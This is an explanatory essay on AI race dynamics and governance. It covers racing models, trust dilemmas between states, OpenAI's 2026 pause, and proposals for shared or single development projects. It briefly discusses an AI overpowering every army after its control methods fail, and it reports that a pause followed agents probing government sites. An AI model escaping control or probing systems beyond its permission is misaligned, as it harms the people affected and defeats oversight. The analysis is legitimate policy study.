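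Attitudes to risk matter too when the averages differ. Suppose a singleton has even odds of an outcome worth 0 or 100, and a multipolar world has even odds of 30 or 50. Someone who cares only about the average would choose the singleton, which averages 50 against 40. A cautious person might value each outcome by its square root, so that going from 0 to 25 is worth as much as going from 25 to 100. The singleton is then worth 5 and the multipolar world about 6.3, so the cautious person would choose the multipolar world. But if the multipolar outcomes were 10 and 30, that world would be worth only about 4.3, and even the cautious person would choose the singleton.

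### Why a close race could be dangerous

The number of AI projects doesn't determine how many powers exist afterwards. A single project could leave power widely spread by sharing its AI with the whole world, and a race among twenty projects could end with one of them holding all the power. Many people who favour a single project are more worried about the race than about what follows it.

Bostrom argued in 2016 that close competition could remove the option of pausing. Some safety measures may depend on the details of a finished AI, so nobody could design them in advance. If they take six months to build and test, a developer with a one-month lead can't add them without letting a less careful rival go first. Close competition could also rule out safety measures that make an AI less capable, such as running it at a hundredth of the speed, which a developer far ahead could accept for a while.

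Restraint is harder with more rivals. If each independently had a 95 per cent chance of agreeing to wait, three rivals would all wait 86 per cent of the time, and twenty only 36 per cent.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put this argument into a mathematical model. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is

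*c* − *s*,

and the team with the highest score wins. With probability *s* the winner's AI works as intended, and with probability 1 − *s* it causes a disaster. Since giving up all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

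Take the case where no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All choose the same safety level in equilibrium, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster if it wins, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The team has no reason to change its safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

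*s* = *μ*/(*en*).

If this is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Safety falls with more teams or more enmity, and rises when skill matters more.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
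|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can make teams less safe. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up. With *e* at 1, a leader ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of only 0.2, because the runner-up would find it worthwhile to overtake a more careful leader. Teams that know less can't tell when the race is this close. Keeping capabilities private helps less consistently. When enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

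Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely, but it can also make it less likely. If each team knows only its own capability, *e* is 0.5 and *μ* is 5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. This is because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

The model leaves out factors that could make the danger smaller or larger. It treats every disaster as equally bad for all the teams, but a small accident mostly hurts the company that caused it, which gives each company a reason to be careful. The model also assumes that only the safety of the winning team's AI matters. If the losing teams later released their own AIs, each of those could also cause a disaster.

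### Do countries have to race?

Supporters of an American race to superintelligence usually argue that China will otherwise get there first. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accepted two of this argument's assumptions: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argued that if these assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

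A superintelligence could give one state complete military dominance only if it could defeat rivals' nuclear deterrents. A nuclear power that saw a rival close to building one would have a strong reason to attack the project, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles in the hope of keeping the war limited. The leading state could try to hide its project, but a large one would be hard to conceal. If rivals could steal its research, they might keep up, and the race would achieve little, but if they couldn't, they would have more reason to attack.

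A state that escaped war might still lose control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman took no position on how likely this is in general, but argued that a decisive advantage makes it more likely. If AI improved gradually, other states would have time to catch up, so a decisive lead probably requires a sudden jump in ability. Methods for controlling weaker systems might fail after such a jump, and there would be almost no time to invent new ones. Losing control would also be most dangerous if the AI could overpower every army.

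Even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners could destroy the democracy it was meant to defend. Whoever controlled it would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. A secret, hurried race to build it would leave little chance to add checks on that power.

Katzke and Futerman concluded that the AI race is a trust dilemma. Each state would rather cooperate if the other does, unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma, and defects only out of fear that the other will. In their illustration, two states that both hold back get 10 each, and two that both race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

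If *q* is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back is the better choice when

10*q* > 2*q* + (1 − *q*),

or when *q* is more than 1/9. A state therefore needs to be only about 11 per cent sure of its rival, and inspections could be far from perfect. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the state would need to be more than 50 per cent sure. If winning alone were worth 12 and restraint still 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would be enough.

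The argument thus depends on how much governments value winning alone. A government that felt sure it could finish a superintelligence before anyone attacked, and then control it, might value victory above restraint. A president who expected to control it personally might do the same, because the concentration of power that threatens a democracy could be very attractive to the person who would hold that power. Katzke and Futerman assume that states put survival first, which obscures this difference between a country's interests and its leaders' interests.

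They gave an example of how fear could start a race even between states that would prefer restraint. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it decides to build. Inspections that cut the chance of China building it to 5 per cent would change that decision without anyone becoming more altruistic.

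Katzke and Futerman argue that such inspections are harder for AI in general than for superintelligence. They cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to confirm a state's compliance often reveal other military secrets. A superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can find. It would also be separate from civilian AI and the wider economy, so inspectors could examine it without learning much else.

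That separation now looks doubtful. The companies closest to superintelligence also sell AI to the public, and they improve their commercial models as they work toward it. Katzke and Futerman themselves warned that control would become harder if better algorithms reduced the computing power needed, or if developers could spread training across many sites. A treaty might have to cover the largest commercial projects too, so countries would give up more by joining.

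Their advice is in tension with the race model, in which knowing more about rivals increases the danger. The teams in that model can't make agreements. A leader has a reason to cut corners if it learns that a rival is catching up, but a reason to stop if it learns that the rival has stopped. Inspectors would do best to report whether states are complying without revealing how capable the states' AIs are.

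### OpenAI's pause

In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest publicly available models. The best open models come from China and are some months behind. One of the three companies stopped briefly, although the race argument suggests that none of them could easily do so.

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that this was the company's second pause in three months. In August, OpenAI had put many training and testing jobs on hold until it could move them to more secure systems, and it prioritized moving safety and alignment work.

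A company with close rivals can therefore pause, at least if the pause lasts less than two weeks. Bostrom's example needed six months, about fifteen times as long. OpenAI also had a reason to stop that the race model leaves out, since another incident could have made customers and governments lose confidence in it. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman expected the new focus on safety to have downsides, but thought them worth accepting to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

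Altman also wanted other developers to join a pause. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, described a September staff meeting at which Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, though agreement might be difficult. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, reported Altman's view that the industry should put egos and competition aside. If the three leading companies all paused, they could wait for about as long as the next developers needed to catch up. That would probably give them months instead of days, but perhaps less than the six months in Bostrom's example.

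By the end of November, OpenAI had proposed shared rules under which developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI described its own pause as a competitive disadvantage and argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground. It also notes that OpenAI did not specify where the first threshold should be or what evidence would show that safeguards are adequate. Until companies agree on who judges the evidence and who can order a halt, a developer could easily accept the rules and then ignore them.

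OpenAI has also published measurements of how well its models predict text, partly to help establish a common measure of progress. Companies would need such a measure to know when they had reached a threshold. But in the race model, publishing these measurements without a binding agreement could make the race more dangerous, because rivals would see how close they were.

### Proposals for a single project

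*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) compares several ways to organise AGI development. One is a national project modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended something similar for AGI. A national project could merge the country's competing companies, which would remove the pressure to cut corners to stay ahead of a domestic competitor. But it could still be racing a foreign project, and foreign rivals might find a government effort more alarming than a commercial one.

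Its secrecy would also weaken democratic control. Only a few leaders in Congress knew about the original Manhattan Project, and Vice President Harry Truman didn't learn about it until Franklin Roosevelt died. A national American project would formally exclude the 95.8 per cent of the world's people who live elsewhere.

An international partnership could include more countries. One model is CERN, the European physics laboratory, which its member states fund and run together. Bostrom thought a "CERN for AGI" would be fairer than a national project and easier for other great powers to accept. But governments could take years to agree on it and fund it, and it might not work as fast as a company. An international staff would also make it harder to stop spies from stealing an AI before it was safe to release.

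Intelsat, the consortium that built a global network of communications satellites, is a more commercial model. Its member countries invested money, earned returns and had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. The United States dominated it at first, then gradually lost influence to other members. A similar arrangement could be realistic for AGI, because the leading country would have a reason to join at the start. But its partners would have to trust that their influence would grow later, and the leading country might have much more to lose by keeping that promise than the United States did with Intelsat.

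Neither kind of partnership would end competition by itself. The Soviet Union and other socialist countries responded to Intelsat by creating their own satellite network, Intersputnik. An international AGI project could prevent such competition only if governments also agreed to stop their own projects and ban private ones.

### Selling shares in AGI

Bostrom proposed a different arrangement, called open global investment. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Foreign powers could then share in the profits and have some say in decisions, which might make them less eager to race or sabotage.

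Bostrom argued that this could be fairer than a national project. He used the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everybody has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Global share ownership has a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, it would be about 0.96. Taxes on the companies' profits could spread the benefits further.

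Votes might be distributed much less equally than profits. In Bostrom's illustration, shares in one class carry 1 vote each and shares in another carry 1,000. If founders held 1 per cent of the shares, all in the second class, and everyone else held shares in the first, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom said votes should ideally be spread widely too, but founders could then lose control and would probably resist.

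The arrangement also depends on the host government keeping its promise not to seize the company, and it would have much more reason to break that promise once the company owned the most powerful technology in the world. Bostrom's remedies include placing data centres in several countries and giving influential people a financial interest in protecting the company's property. Foreign governments could also hold keys that keep the company's machines running. Suppose nine countries hold one key each, and the data centres work only while at least four of them send regular approval. It would then take six countries withholding approval to stop the machines. This would work only as long as the host country couldn't remove or bypass the locks.

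Bostrom didn't take a side between one company and several. If AGI resembles earlier technologies, competition should bring lower prices and faster progress. If AGI might get out of control, a single leading company would be freer to pause. Governments could create such a company by allowing mergers, giving it subsidies or licences, and blocking its rivals. But the more these measures reduced competition, the more everyone else would depend on the company's directors and the host government to behave well.

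Of the plans Bostrom compared, open global investment would be the quickest to start, because much of it resembles how AI companies already raise money. It is less convincing as a way to prevent conflict. Bostrom acknowledged that a country that owned shares might still build its own AGI, because the host government could restrict exports of the best systems. Dividends would do little to protect that country if the host had a decisive military advantage. Bostrom intended the plan for the period before full superintelligence and expected governance to need rethinking after that, so the plan leaves open whether the world should eventually have a singleton.

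### Keeping many developers

The opposite strategy is to keep AI power widely spread. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI in 2015, arguing that if everybody has AI, no person or small group can have an AI superpower. Bostrom thought publishing AI research would generally help keep power spread, but he also described a case where it would concentrate it.

Suppose building an AGI takes several key ideas, and a lone researcher has a 10 per cent chance of finding each one in a given period. Ten researchers working together have about a 65 per cent chance of finding each. If five ideas are still missing, the team is about 11,700 times as likely as the lone researcher to find them all. If others have published four of the five, the team is only 6.5 times as likely to find the last one. Publishing research openly could therefore let a small group finish first, and if computers were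 already powerful enough to run its AGI, that group might take control before anyone could copy it. If computing power is the main limit, openness would instead help the companies and governments that own the most chips.

OpenAI now supports a more limited version of Musk's idea. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition helps prevent power from concentrating, and that people should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to them. Several developers would keep competing, but only within limits they all accepted. In a separate statement, OpenAI promised to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

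Competition with limits could combine some advantages of a single project with some of having several. The leading companies could all pause without losing ground to one another, and each would still face rivals that could expose its mistakes. But the limits would have to bind companies that hadn't helped write them, including those in countries that saw the rules as a way to hold them back. If a single unsafe AI could cause a disaster, rules with no penalty would fail against even one determined cheat.

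A strong enough treaty might need inspectors in every large data centre, or the treaty-enforcing AI that *AI 2027* describes. If no government could leave the treaty, it would share a singleton's main danger, which is that nobody outside could correct it. Letting members leave would avoid that danger, but the treaty might collapse when one of them thought it could win the race. A single national or international project would need the same treaty to keep rivals from starting. If governments could enforce it, they could limit the race without merging their projects, so they would have much less need for a single one.
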